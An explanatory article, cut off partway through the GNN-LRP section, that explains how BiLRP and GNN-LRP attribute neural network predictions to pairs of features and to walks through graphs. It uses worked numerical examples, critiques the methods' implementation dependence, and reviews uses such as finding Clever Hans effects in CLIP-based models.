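# BiLRP and GNN-LRP: explaining neural network predictions by interactions between inputs

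## How relevance scores work, and why scoring inputs one by one is not enough

BiLRP and GNN-LRP explain the predictions of neural networks. Most explanation methods score each input feature (a pixel, a word, an atom) separately, but these two score combinations of features that act together. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, by Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, presents BiLRP for similarity models, which take two inputs and return a number for how alike they are. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, by Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, presents GNN-LRP for graph neural networks (GNNs), which take a graph as input and update each node from its neighbours at every layer. The two teams overlap and are both based mainly at TU Berlin and BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data. Historians of science from a Max Planck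 institute in Berlin also worked on BiLRP. Both papers came out as preprints in 2020 and in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

One reason to explain a model's predictions is to find cases of the Clever Hans effect, in which the model reaches the right answer by relying on an irrelevant feature of the data. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture. Schnake and colleagues examine a known case, an image classifier that detects dumbbells partly by the arm holding them.

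### Attribution and its trouble with depth

An attribution divides a model's output into contributions from parts of its input. The signed share that goes to a part is its relevance. The textbook way to get such a division is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its slopes at some chosen point:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}) \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

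Here $\tilde{x}$ is a root point, a nearby input at which the output is zero, and the i-th term of the sum is the relevance of feature i. The expansion is first-order, so each term involves only one feature. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that a feature scores high if it differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it. Their example is a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one weak sample, they attribute the low prediction to low cement content and young age, partly offset by a large amount of blast furnace slag.

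Many networks have a convenient root point close to zero. In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. If the neurons have no biases (constants added to the sum), the network is positively homogeneous, meaning that f(tx) = t·f(x) for every t > 0, so halving the input halves the output. The slopes then stay the same along the line from the input towards zero, so a root point just beside zero makes the expansion exact. Each feature's relevance is then its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it. This attribution is called Gradient × Input.

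This method takes little compute, but it works poorly in deep networks. Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself. Researchers call this gradient shattering. Locally the gradient resembles white noise, and in the worst case the number of places where it jumps grows exponentially with depth. Choosing a different root point does not easily solve this, because the search for one can end at an adversarial example, an image that looks the same to a person but gives a much lower output.

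### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It divides the output score step by step instead of taking a single gradient through the whole network. A forward pass computes the prediction and stores every neuron's activation. A backward pass then splits the output score among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. It adds up the shares each neuron receives and splits the total the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features.

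What counts as a contribution depends on the rule. The one that matters most for BiLRP and GNN-LRP is LRP-γ:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma\, w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma\, w_{j'k}^{+})}\; R_k$$

In this formula, $a_j$ is the activation of neuron j in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from j to neuron k in the layer above, and $R_k$ is the relevance of k that the formula redistributes to the lower layer. $w^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The user chooses γ (gamma), which must be zero or more, and larger values give positive weights more influence.

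Take one neuron with inputs 1 and 1, weights 2 and −1, and relevance 1 to share.

| γ | Contributions | Their sum | Shares of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and −1 | 1 | 2 and −1 |
| 1 | 4 and −1 | 3 | 4/3 and −1/3 |
| 10 | 22 and −1 | 21 | 22/21 and −1/21 |

The benefit is clearer when the two inputs nearly cancel. If the second weight is −1.9 instead, the contributions at γ = 0 add up to only 0.1, so the shares become 20 and −19. With γ = 1, they are about 1.9 and −0.9. A deep network contains many such near-cancellations across successive layers.

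In every row of the table, the shares add up to 1. This is an example of conservation, which means that the relevance scores sum to the model's output. Samek and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, because what flows into a neuron flows out again. Conservation holds exactly only without biases, since a bias takes a share that never reaches an input feature. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proved that it also fails in some transformers, the networks behind language models, if the scores leave out the positional encodings, the numbers that mark each word's position. Conservation is not enough to determine which γ to use, since the shares 2 and −1 satisfy it and so do 4/3 and −1/3.

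The reasons for using a positive γ are mostly practical. With γ = 0 in every layer, LRP on a bias-free ReLU network is exactly Gradient × Input and has the same noise. Larger values, especially in the lower layers, make the scores more robust, according to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), and bring them closer to Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every possible subset of the other features. That average usually takes far too much computation for a big network. Practitioners tend to use different rules in different layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), for example, uses the γ rule only in the middle layers and other rules near the output and the input. The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that such mixtures are empirically more faithful to the model than any single rule. LRP is also fast. Samek and colleagues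 computed 204 explanations per second with it on VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

The theory behind the rules is deep Taylor decomposition, from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). It uses a separate Taylor expansion at each neuron instead of one for the whole network. The derivation of the γ rule treats a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant. It then shrinks the neuron's inputs until the activation reaches zero, with positively weighted inputs shrinking (1 + γ) times as fast as the rest, and expands around that root point. For the neuron in the table with γ = 1, the inputs become 1 − 2t and 1 − t. The weighted sum is then 2(1 − 2t) − (1 − t) = 1 − 3t, which is zero at t = 1/3, so the root point is (1/3, 2/3). The first-order terms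 are 2·(1 − 1/3) = 4/3 and −1·(1 − 2/3) = −1/3, the same shares as before. With γ = 0, the root point is the origin and the terms are 2 and −1.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved that if the root points used in this derivation stay constant locally, the decomposition gives much the same result as Gradient × Input. If the root points move with the input, a suitable choice of them can produce any explanation. In a small test network, they also found many root points outside the region where the expansion is valid. The γ rule is therefore one consistent choice among very many, and has to be justified by how well it works. To give relevance propagation a firmer theoretical basis, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) proposes replacing the conservation heuristic with a variational principle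 that picks out a unique flow of relevance.

### When inputs multiply

Giving each input a single score makes sense when the output is, at least locally, a sum of terms that each depend on only one input, but not when inputs are multiplied. For example, if y = x·x′ with x = 2 and x′ = 3, then y = 6. Setting either input to zero makes the output zero, so neither input contributes anything without the other.

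The first-order expansion around zero gives both inputs a score of zero here, because both slopes are zero at that point. Gradient × Input at the actual values gives each input 6, for a total of 12, twice the output of 6. Splitting the output equally would satisfy conservation and give each input 3. But these are also the right scores for y = x + x′ with both inputs at 3, where each input adds 3 regardless of the other's value, so a reader who has only the scores cannot tell the two functions apart.

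The missing 6 is in the second-order term of the expansion that multiplies the mixed derivative ∂²y/∂x∂x′ = 1 by x·x′, so it belongs to x and x′ jointly. An explanation that scores groups of features acting jointly is called a higher-order explanation.

Similarity models and GNNs both contain such products. A similarity model typically runs its two inputs through the same network and takes the dot product of the two output vectors, so features of one input multiply features of the other. A GNN multiplies by the graph's connection matrix at every layer, so its output depends on products of edges. BiLRP therefore scores pairs of features, one from each input, and GNN-LRP scores walks, which are the sequences of nodes that information follows through the layers. Both methods use LRP to compute these scores.

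The same problem arises with words. Schnake and colleagues trained a GNN to classify the sentiment of sentences and compared it with a bag-of-words model, which has no layers in which words could interact. On a sentence containing "didn't like", the bag-of-words model counted "like" as positive despite the word before it, while the GNN took the two words together. Word-by-word scores explain the bag-of-words model well enough, but for the GNN they would leave out the interaction between "didn't" and "like". Schnake and colleagues also point out that, for graphs in general, a high score for a node does not show whether the node matters by itself or because of its connections.

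### Does the score depend on how the network is written?

The main objection to LRP is that its scores depend on how a network is written as well as on what it computes. Two networks that return the same output for every input should have the same explanation, a requirement called implementation invariance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits LRP with this property only for standard rules on particular families of architecture. It adds that under certain rules LRP can assign relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output.

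You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give a three-number example. Let y = x₁·x₂·x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4, so y = 24, and use the LRP rule that splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), they are 12, 6 and 6. Nothing about the function has changed. (Crediting all 24 to the triple would remove this particular ambiguity, which is one more argument for scoring groups.)

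You and colleagues then tested the point on a trained model. They built two small networks with attention layers, which transformers rely on, and left out the softmax step so that the order of the matrix multiplications would not affect the output. The networks shared their weights and differed only in which multiplication came first. Both classified 14 × 14 pixel images of handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The relevance scores, computed with the rules of *AttnLRP* (2024), a version of LRP for transformers, had a correlation of 0.79 between the two networks, whereas an invariant method would give 1. The scores were also compared with leave-one-out, which removes one pixel at a time and records the change in output. The correlation was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

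The 0.79 is the more damaging result because it does not depend on an external benchmark. Leave-one-out is a questionable benchmark for products, since in the example above it gives each of the three inputs a score of 24, for a total of 72, when the output is 24. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, yet its scores correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37. The experiment tested the rule for products inside attention in one toy network, so it does not measure how large the γ rule's errors are in ordinary ReLU layers. However, earlier counterexamples did involve rearranged ReLU operations. BiLRP and GNN-LRP run LRP internally, so they are exposed to the same problem.

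One reply from defenders of LRP is to rewrite networks in a standard form before explaining them, for instance by merging a normalisation step into the layer before it, and then to search systematically for good rule settings. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) does this, and concedes that people often neglect the search. Merging helps image networks, but You et al. point out that it does not apply to the product and softmax rules in transformers.

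The other reply is that users choose the rules for robustness and can check the result by removing inputs. The standard check, pixel-flipping, deletes features from the most to the least relevant and tracks the output, which should fall quickly if the scores are faithful. LRP does well on such tests, even when its critics run them. On film reviews from the IMDB dataset, You and colleagues measured the gap in output between deleting the least relevant words first and deleting the most relevant first, where a larger gap is better. The gap was 6.36 for the *AttnLRP* rules and 6.75 for a simpler LRP variant, compared with 3.14 for leave-one-out and −0.72 for Integrated Gradients. In removal tests on models of single-cell biology, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) also found LRP the most faithful of the methods it compared, ahead of Integrated Gradients and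 Gradient × Input.

I would not lean on these tests too hard.

Removal tests can mislead. Samek and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients produced the steepest initial drop on VGG-16, but a picture of a dog that had lost most of its score after 10% of the flipping still looked almost intact. The deletions had in effect created an adversarial example. Removal tests also use only the order of the relevance scores, so for the neuron in the table, 2 and −1 would get the same result as 4/3 and −1/3.

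## BiLRP: explaining a similarity score by pairs of features

The two vectors whose dot product gives the similarity score are called embeddings. In the simplest case the embedding is a linear map, so the score is ⟨Wx, Wx′⟩ for some matrix W. Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of features:

$$y(x,x') = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i},\, W_{:,i'}\rangle \; x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

Here $W_{:,i}$ is the i-th column of W, and each term is the relevance of the pair (i, i′). Take W = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], x = (1, 2) and x′ = (3, 1). The embeddings are (1, 3) and (3, 4), so the similarity is 1·3 + 3·4 = 15. The pair scores are:

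| | x′₁ = 3 | x′₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 6 | 1 |
| x₂ = 2 | 6 | 2 |

The pair scores add up to 15, and 12 of that depends on the first feature of x′. Summing each row gives the two features of x scores of 7 and 8, but these totals don't show which feature of x′ each feature of x interacts with.

### From second derivatives to BiLRP

Useful embeddings come from nonlinear networks, so the sum above no longer applies directly. Eberle and colleagues handle this with a Taylor expansion around a point just beside zero, (εx, εx′). A bias-free ReLU network has an embedding of zero there. The constant term therefore vanishes, and so do the first-order terms, because each one multiplies a slope of one embedding by the value of the other. Only terms with one feature from each input survive:

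$$R_{ii'} = x_i\, x'_{i'}\, \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\, \partial x'_{i'}}$$

The method is called Hessian × Product because the matrix of second derivatives is the Hessian. It is the pairwise counterpart of Gradient × Input, so the derivatives at the actual inputs can replace those near zero, and the scores add up to y exactly. It is also as noisy as Gradient × Input in deep networks.

In fact it needs nothing more than Gradient × Input. If the embedding has h dimensions, one run per dimension for each input, 2h in all, gives every pair score. BiLRP keeps this structure and runs LRP in place of the gradient:

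$$\text{BiLRP}(y,x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x')$$

In this formula, $\phi_m$ is the m-th embedding dimension, and ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other to form a matrix. In the worked example, the first dimension gives relevance (1, 0) to the features of x and (3, 0) to those of x′, and their outer product is [[3, 0], [0, 0]]. The second dimension gives (1, 2) and (3, 1), and their outer product is [[3, 1], [6, 2]]. The two matrices add up to the table above.

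No weight in that example is negative, so the γ setting of LRP doesn't affect the scores. It does affect them if the same two inputs are given a single embedding dimension, 3x₁ − x₂. The embeddings are then 1 and 8, so the similarity is 8. With γ = 0, which turns BiLRP back into Hessian × Product, the pair scores are 27, −3, −18 and 2. With γ = 1, they are about 12.7, −0.7, −4.2 and 0.2. Both sets add up to 8, but the scores cancel far less with γ = 1. The last score is positive in both sets even though x₂ and x′₂ each lower their own embedding, because the product of two negative shares is positive. A positive pair score therefore doesn't mean that either feature raised its own embedding.

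Eberle and colleagues did not simply swap one method for the other. They derived a rule that passes relevance from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons in the layer below:

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} s_{jk}\; s_{j'k'}\; R_{kk'}$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the share of neuron k's relevance that the γ rule gives to neuron j, and $s_{j'k'}$ is the same share for the other input. This pairwise rule comes from a second-order deep Taylor decomposition, with the root point where neurons k and k′ both switch off. The derivation treats the relevance of a pair as the product of its two activations and a constant. The informal argument for treating this factor as constant is that each activation enters it only through large sums, which dilute the activation's effect. That is plausible for wide layers, but the derivation gives no bound on the error.

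Applying the rule directly takes too much computation. The first layers of VGG-16 hold about a million neurons for a 128 × 128 pixel image, which makes 10¹² pairs. But each pair's share is a product of two ordinary LRP shares, one for each input. At the top layer, the relevance of a pair is $a_k a_{k'}$ if k and k′ are the same embedding dimension and zero otherwise, which is already a sum of products over m. Each step down preserves that form, so the two inputs can be processed separately and combined only at the end. This reduces the work per layer from (number of neurons)² to (number of neurons) × 2h, with identical results.

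The reduction in computation depends on h. At layer 31 of VGG-16, just before the classifier, a 128 × 128 image has 8,192 embedding dimensions, so one explanation would take 16,384 LRP passes. Eberle and colleagues added a random projection down to 100 dimensions, which cuts this to 200 passes. They then explain the projected model's score, which approximates the original.

Conservation follows from the factored form. If the scores from each LRP pass add up to $\phi_m(x)$ or $\phi_m(x')$, the pair scores add up to $\sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x') = y$. As with LRP itself, this holds exactly only without biases. For example, if the embedding is x + 1, with x = 2 and x′ = 3, the similarity is 3·4 = 12, but the pair (x, x′) accounts for only 6. The other 6 comes from terms that contain the bias. Pretrained networks usually have biases, so in practice the scores add up to y only approximately.

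### Matching digits with a known answer

For most networks, the correct explanation is unknown, so Eberle and colleagues built a test case where it is known. A hand-written program takes two random sequences of six digits and counts the matches between them, and the matching pairs are the correct explanation. They trained a network to reproduce the program's output. Each digit was represented by a vector of ten non-negative numbers, correlated with the vectors of other digits to make the task harder. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a 50-dimensional embedding, and it reached a mean squared error of 10⁻³.

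The comparison measured the cosine similarity between each method's 6 × 6 matrix of digit pairs and the true matrix, where 1 is a perfect match. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 scored 0.89 and Hessian × Product scored 0.77. Hessian × Product found the matches but added spurious negative scores, which BiLRP's positive γ mostly removed. Of the other two baselines, "Saliency" squares the product of the two input values without using the model and scored 0.31, and "Curvature" squares the second derivative without using the input values and scored 0.30.

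The meaningful margin is therefore 0.12, over the only serious baseline. The best γ in this test was small but positive, and finding it required a ground truth that users of real models do not have. The test also assumes that a network and a program with the same outputs must have the same explanation. LRP does not guarantee this, since its scores can depend on how a network is implemented.

### What VGG-16 matches

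The same team explained similarities between photographs at layer 31 of VGG-16, with γ falling from 0.5 in the lower layers to zero in the top ones. Some matches were sensible, such as the eyes of two birds or the noses of two aeroplanes. Elsewhere the model matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head, or based its score on a small white calf at the edge of a picture instead of the large animals in it. In one cluttered pair of photographs, it failed to match two cats.

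They then asked which layer would transfer best to other kinds of image. On faces, the layer-31 similarity came mostly from the eyes or nose, while the layer-17 similarity drew on a much broader set of features. This suggested that the top layer had discarded too much. To check, they trained linear support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, on each layer's activations. The images came from UFI and LFW, two collections of face photographs, and from the illustrations in Sphaera, a corpus of 358 astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century.

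| Dataset | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFI | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| LFW | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Sphaera | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Accuracy on UFI fell from 0.62 at layer 17 to 0.19 at layer 31, as predicted. But the explanations were a poor guide to the size of the drop. On Sphaera, the layer-31 similarity also rested on a reduced set of lines, yet accuracy barely changed. The drop on UFI may also be due to the smaller size of layer 31. For a 64 × 64 face image, layer 17 has 16,384 activations and layer 31 has 2,048, so the classifier has far fewer activations with which to tell 605 people apart. Eberle and colleagues did not separate this effect from overspecialisation.

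One study examined invariance, meaning that a model still finds two images similar after something in them has moved or turned. It measured invariance by dividing the average similarity of nearby video frames by the average similarity of all pairs of frames. On sports videos, this ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, which suggests steadily better invariance. BiLRP was then used to find where the similarity came from in some of the clips. For a diver, it came from parts of her rotating body. For a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizable part came from the corner flag behind him, which had not moved. In a golf clip, part came from a small red object in the grass. These few selected clips do not show how much of the 4.00 is spurious, but they do show that the ratio can overstate invariance, because matches between things that stayed still also raise it.

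The same fault appeared in pairs of Sphaera illustrations that differed by a rotation, where the high similarity came mainly from fixed elements at the centre or the border. Here the team tried to fix the fault by changing the model to compare all flips and rotations of both images and return the highest score. BiLRP then showed matches between rotated letters, but the triangular shadow of a planet, part of the picture's subject, remained largely unmatched.

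### The astronomical tables

Historians want to know which early modern textbooks reprint the same numerical tables, because shared tables are evidence of how knowledge spread. Labelling pairs of tables by similarity takes experts a long time, but labelling single digits is easy. Eberle and colleagues therefore designed a network that needs only a few hundred labelled digits and a similar number of patches from pages without tables.

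The first part of the model is a convolutional network that marks where each digit from 0 to 9 appears on the page. The rest is fixed by hand. A "min" operation works as a logical AND to detect two adjacent digits, and a "max" works as an OR over several possible spacings. A sum over the page then gives the total activation for each of the 100 digit pairs from 00 to 99. The similarity of two tables is the dot product of these 100 numbers. Both min and max are positively homogeneous, so BiLRP still applies.

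The validation used one pair of tables with identical content. For the new network, BiLRP connected matching digits, including sequences printed at different positions on the page. For VGG-16 at layer 17, the connections did not distinguish between digits, and some of the score came from the table borders. The team concluded that BiLRP clearly establishes that the new network is better at this task. They presented the use of a single pair as a strength, since comparing similarity scores alone would have needed far more data.

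Explaining one pair of tables is enough to expose a fault, such as matching borders, but not to show that the new network is reliable. That network is built to discard where on the page each digit pair occurs, so two tables with the same digit pairs in a different arrangement would score as high as true copies. An explanation of two tables already known to be identical cannot reveal this kind of error.

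### Clever Hans effects in models trained without labels

The most important use of BiLRP so far is on models that learn from unlabelled data and then serve as the base for many others. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined four such models, including PubMedCLIP, a medical version of OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with captions.

The dataset combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from a US National Institutes of Health archive with 535 from a collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed COVID-19. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every archive image in the test set correctly, but raised false alarms on ten of the 25 GitHub test images without COVID-19 (40%). BiLRP, applied to two pairs of COVID-positive scans, traced their similarity to text annotations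 printed on the images, without needing the diagnosis labels or the source of each image. The accuracy figures alone do not prove that text caused the false alarms, because all the positive images came from GitHub and the two collections may differ in other ways.

The evidence on ordinary photographs is stronger because Kauffmann and colleagues changed the images and measured the effect. For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed CLIP relying on a logo in the corner, while two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck. They then inserted a logo into every test image. Accuracy at telling eight kinds of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5% with CLIP and hardly changed with the other two. When they removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with the logo recovered to 85.0%. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* had already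 reported that classifiers trained with labels rely on the logo. The new finding is that the shared base model does too. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* describes such base models as a single point of failure, and traces PubMedCLIP's reliance on text back to CLIP.

For pictures of fish, all three general models responded to the people in the photographs and hardly at all to the fish. On a rebalanced test set of images that all contained people, BarlowTwins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% and SimCLR from 82.2% to 78.6%. An ordinary supervised network also lost two points, so this fault explains only part of SimCLR's drop. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise two crops of one image as the same, and a person in the middle of the picture is enough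 to solve that task.

### Pairs of words

Transformers need different LRP rules because attention and layer normalisation break conservation. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) treats the attention weights and the normalising denominator as constants during the backward pass, and uses LRP with γ = 0 in the other layers. BiLRP's advantage over Hessian × Product in its tests therefore comes from the transformer rules, not from γ.

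Their main test adapts the digit task to words. They trained a model based on the language model BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share, then compared explanations of its predictions with the true noun pairs. BiLRP reached a cosine similarity of 0.81. Hessian × Product reached 0.62, which is worse than the 0.67 from simply comparing the embeddings of individual words. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on test data, so some of the difference between BiLRP's score and a perfect one may be due to the model's errors rather than BiLRP's.

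A second test, on real sentence pairs, added words back to an empty sentence, most relevant first, and measured how fast the embedding approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP did best across the models and datasets tested. But this test first sums the scores for word pairs into one score per word, so it cannot show whether the pair scores are right.

Vasileiou and Eberle then explained all 1,379 test pairs of a standard similarity benchmark and added up relevance by part of speech. Noun-noun and noun-verb pairs contributed much of the similarity. In BERT with averaged word embeddings, the largest contribution came from matching separator tokens, which mark the end of each sentence and have no meaning. SBERT, a version trained for similarity, relied on these tokens much less, and its rank correlation with human judgements was 0.85, compared with 0.47 for BERT. In biomedical text, SBERT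 and BERT mostly matched identical or closely related words. That works for similar sentences, but all the models were less accurate on dissimilar ones.

Each explanation took about two minutes on a 12 GB graphics processor from 2016, because BiLRP runs a backward pass through the model for every one of the embedding's 768 dimensions, for both sentences. The results for a sentence can be stored and reused in other pairs, which saves time when comparing one query with many documents.

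### Integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP

Two other methods also score pairs but define the scores differently. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) extends Integrated Gradients to two inputs. For each input, it averages the derivatives of all embedding dimensions along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one. This average is called the integrated Jacobian. The pair scores come from multiplying the two integrated Jacobians together with each input's difference from its reference. On the worked example, this gives the same four numbers as BiLRP, because the derivatives of a linear map are the same everywhere. For a bias-free ReLU network with zero as the reference, the method reduces to Hessian × Product, so averaging along the path does not reduce gradient noise.

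This method is attractive because its scores depend only on the function, not on how the network is written, and can add up exactly even when there are biases. For the sum to be exact, the reference must have a similarity of zero with every other input, which requires fine-tuning the model, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025). An approximate version works on unmodified models. The path also adds computation. In one example with a similarity of 0.82, using 500 steps gave an error of 10⁻³. A straightforward implementation would need 500 times as many backward passes as BiLRP, though they can run in batches.

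*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, which explains a similarity score without using derivatives. FIxLIP hides random sets of image patches and words, records the similarity each time, and fits a formula to the results by least squares. The formula has a constant, a score for each patch or word alone, and a score for every pair, including pairs within the image or within the text. The user sets the probability p that each patch or word stays visible. A high p keeps the masked inputs close to realistic ones.

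BiLRP does not assign scores to those within-input pairs. If "not" changes the meaning of "good" in one sentence, BiLRP can only spread the effect over pairs that link each word to the other sentence. FIxLIP, on the other hand, measures how the score changes when parts of the input are removed, which includes the model's reactions to damaged images that were not in its training data. But it doesn't need access to the network's weights, whereas BiLRP needs a suitable rule for every layer.

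FIxLIP takes a lot of computation because it needs many masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million similarity values per explanation, but got them from far fewer runs of the network. Image and text pass through separate encoders, so m masked images and m masked texts give m² combinations, which made the whole procedure about five times faster. The number of pairs is another limit. With 196 patches and 30 words there are 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs the team suggests scoring only a subset, such as the pairs among the 72 most important patches and words.

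They compared FIxLIP with XCLIP, a derivative-based method that scores only pairs of one word and one patch. FIxLIP was better at predicting the similarity of masked inputs, which is what it is fitted to do. XCLIP was better at linking each word to the right object in a collage of four pictures. It placed 0.92 of its total score weight correctly, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 for the versions of FIxLIP and at most 0.37 for methods that score each patch and word alone. BiLRP was not among the baselines, and Vasileiou and Eberle compared it only with Hessian × Product and simpler methods, so these experiments do not show how BiLRP compares with FIxLIP or XCLIP.

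## GNN-LRP: explaining a graph network's prediction by walks

A GNN keeps a vector of numbers for each node of its input graph. Every layer updates these vectors in two steps:

$$\text{aggregate: } Z_t = \Lambda H_{t-1} \qquad\quad \text{combine: } H_{t,K} = \mathcal{C}_t(Z_{t,K})$$

$H_t$ holds the node vectors after layer t, one row per node. The matrix Λ represents the graph and contains the strength of the connection between each pair of nodes. It usually includes a self-loop on each node, so the node keeps its own information. For each node K, the aggregate step adds up the vectors of the nodes connected to it, weighted by connection strength, and the combine step passes the sum through $\mathcal{C}_t$, a small neural network. After T layers, a readout function turns the node vectors into a prediction.

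This calculation uses the initial node vectors $H_0$ once, but it uses Λ at every layer. An ordinary attribution scores the entries of $H_0$, which gives one score per node. Schnake and colleagues argue that such a score may reflect only the node's role in the first layer, so they treat Λ as the true input.

A graph with two nodes is enough to see the difference. Suppose A and B are joined and each has a self-loop, so every entry of Λ is 1. Their initial values are 1 and 2, the network has two layers with all weights equal to 1, and the readout adds up the two nodes. Both nodes hold 3 after the first layer and 6 after the second, so the output is 12. In terms of the connections, the output is

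$$f(\Lambda) = \sum_{I,J,K} \lambda_{IJ}\,\lambda_{JK}\,h_I$$

where $\lambda_{IJ}$ is the connection from node I to node J and $h_I$ is the initial value of I. Each term multiplies two connections because there are two layers. With T layers, the output is a polynomial of degree T in the connections. In a ReLU network this is true only locally, since the polynomial changes whenever a neuron switches on or off.

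### From bags of edges to walks

Schnake and colleagues expand this polynomial around sΛ, a copy of the graph with every connection shrunk by a factor s that goes to zero. They require the combine and readout functions to be piecewise linear and positively homogeneous, as ReLU layers without biases are. Then f(sΛ) = sᵀf(Λ), where the exponent T is the number of layers, and only the terms of order T survive. The derivatives in the lower-order terms shrink to zero along with the connections, and a polynomial of degree T has no derivatives of higher order. The output therefore splits exactly into one score for each bag of T edges:

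$$R_{B} = \Big(\prod_{e} \frac{\lambda_e^{\,n_e}}{n_e!}\Big)\;\frac{\partial^T f}{\prod_{e} \partial \lambda_e^{\,n_e}}$$

A bag is a collection in which order does not matter and an edge can occur more than once. In the formula, $n_e$ is the number of times edge e occurs in the bag B, and the factorials correct for repeats. In the example, the bag containing A's self-loop twice has a second derivative of 2, and dividing by 2! gives a score of 1. The bag with one connection from A to B and one from B to A has a score of 3.

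That 3 combines two different routes. Information can go from A to B and back, which contributes 1, or from B to A and back, which contributes 2. A walk keeps them apart because it lists the nodes in order, one per layer. The example has eight walks:

| Start | Walks | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB | 1 | 4 |
| B | BBB, BBA, BAB, BAA | 2 | 8 |

An ordinary attribution would give these totals as the node scores, 4 for A and 8 for B. But the only walks that stay on one node are AAA, which scores 1, and BBB, which scores 2. The other 9 of the 12 comes from walks that use both nodes. Deleting B confirms this, because it leaves an output of 1, the score of AAA, rather than A's total of 4.

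Edge scores have a similar limitation. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic jam at a road junction. Scores for single roads show which ones bring cars in and which ones take them out, but not which way the cars from a given road leave. A planner needs to know that to place an overpass.

Scoring walks loses no information compared with scoring bags, since the scores of the walks in a bag add up to the bag's score. Walk scores are also easier to compute. Extracting a T-th derivative from a large network is difficult, but Schnake and colleagues prove that a walk's score needs only a chain of first derivatives, one per layer, each multiplied by the connection the walk crosses. They call this method GNN-GI, because it nests one Gradient × Input step inside another, and use it as a baseline.

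### Running LRP along a walk

GNN-GI has the weaknesses of Gradient × Input: noise in deep networks, and scores that no longer add up to the output when neurons have biases. GNN-LRP replaces each gradient step with an LRP step. For a graph convolutional network (GCN), whose combine step is one layer of weights followed by a ReLU, the rule is:

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\;R_{kL\ldots}$$

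Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for the neurons inside them. $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the relevance that has reached neuron k of node K along the rest of the walk, and $w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$ is the weight adjusted by LRP-γ. The rule adds up only what neuron j receives from the neurons of node K, while ordinary LRP would add up what it receives from every neuron in the layer above. This keeps relevance that arrives through different nodes separate.

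For the walk BAB, the calculation starts from B's value of 6 at the top. Half of that came from A, so the partial walk AB gets 3. Two thirds of A's value after the first layer came from B, so the full walk gets 2, as in the table. γ does not affect the result here because all the weights are positive.

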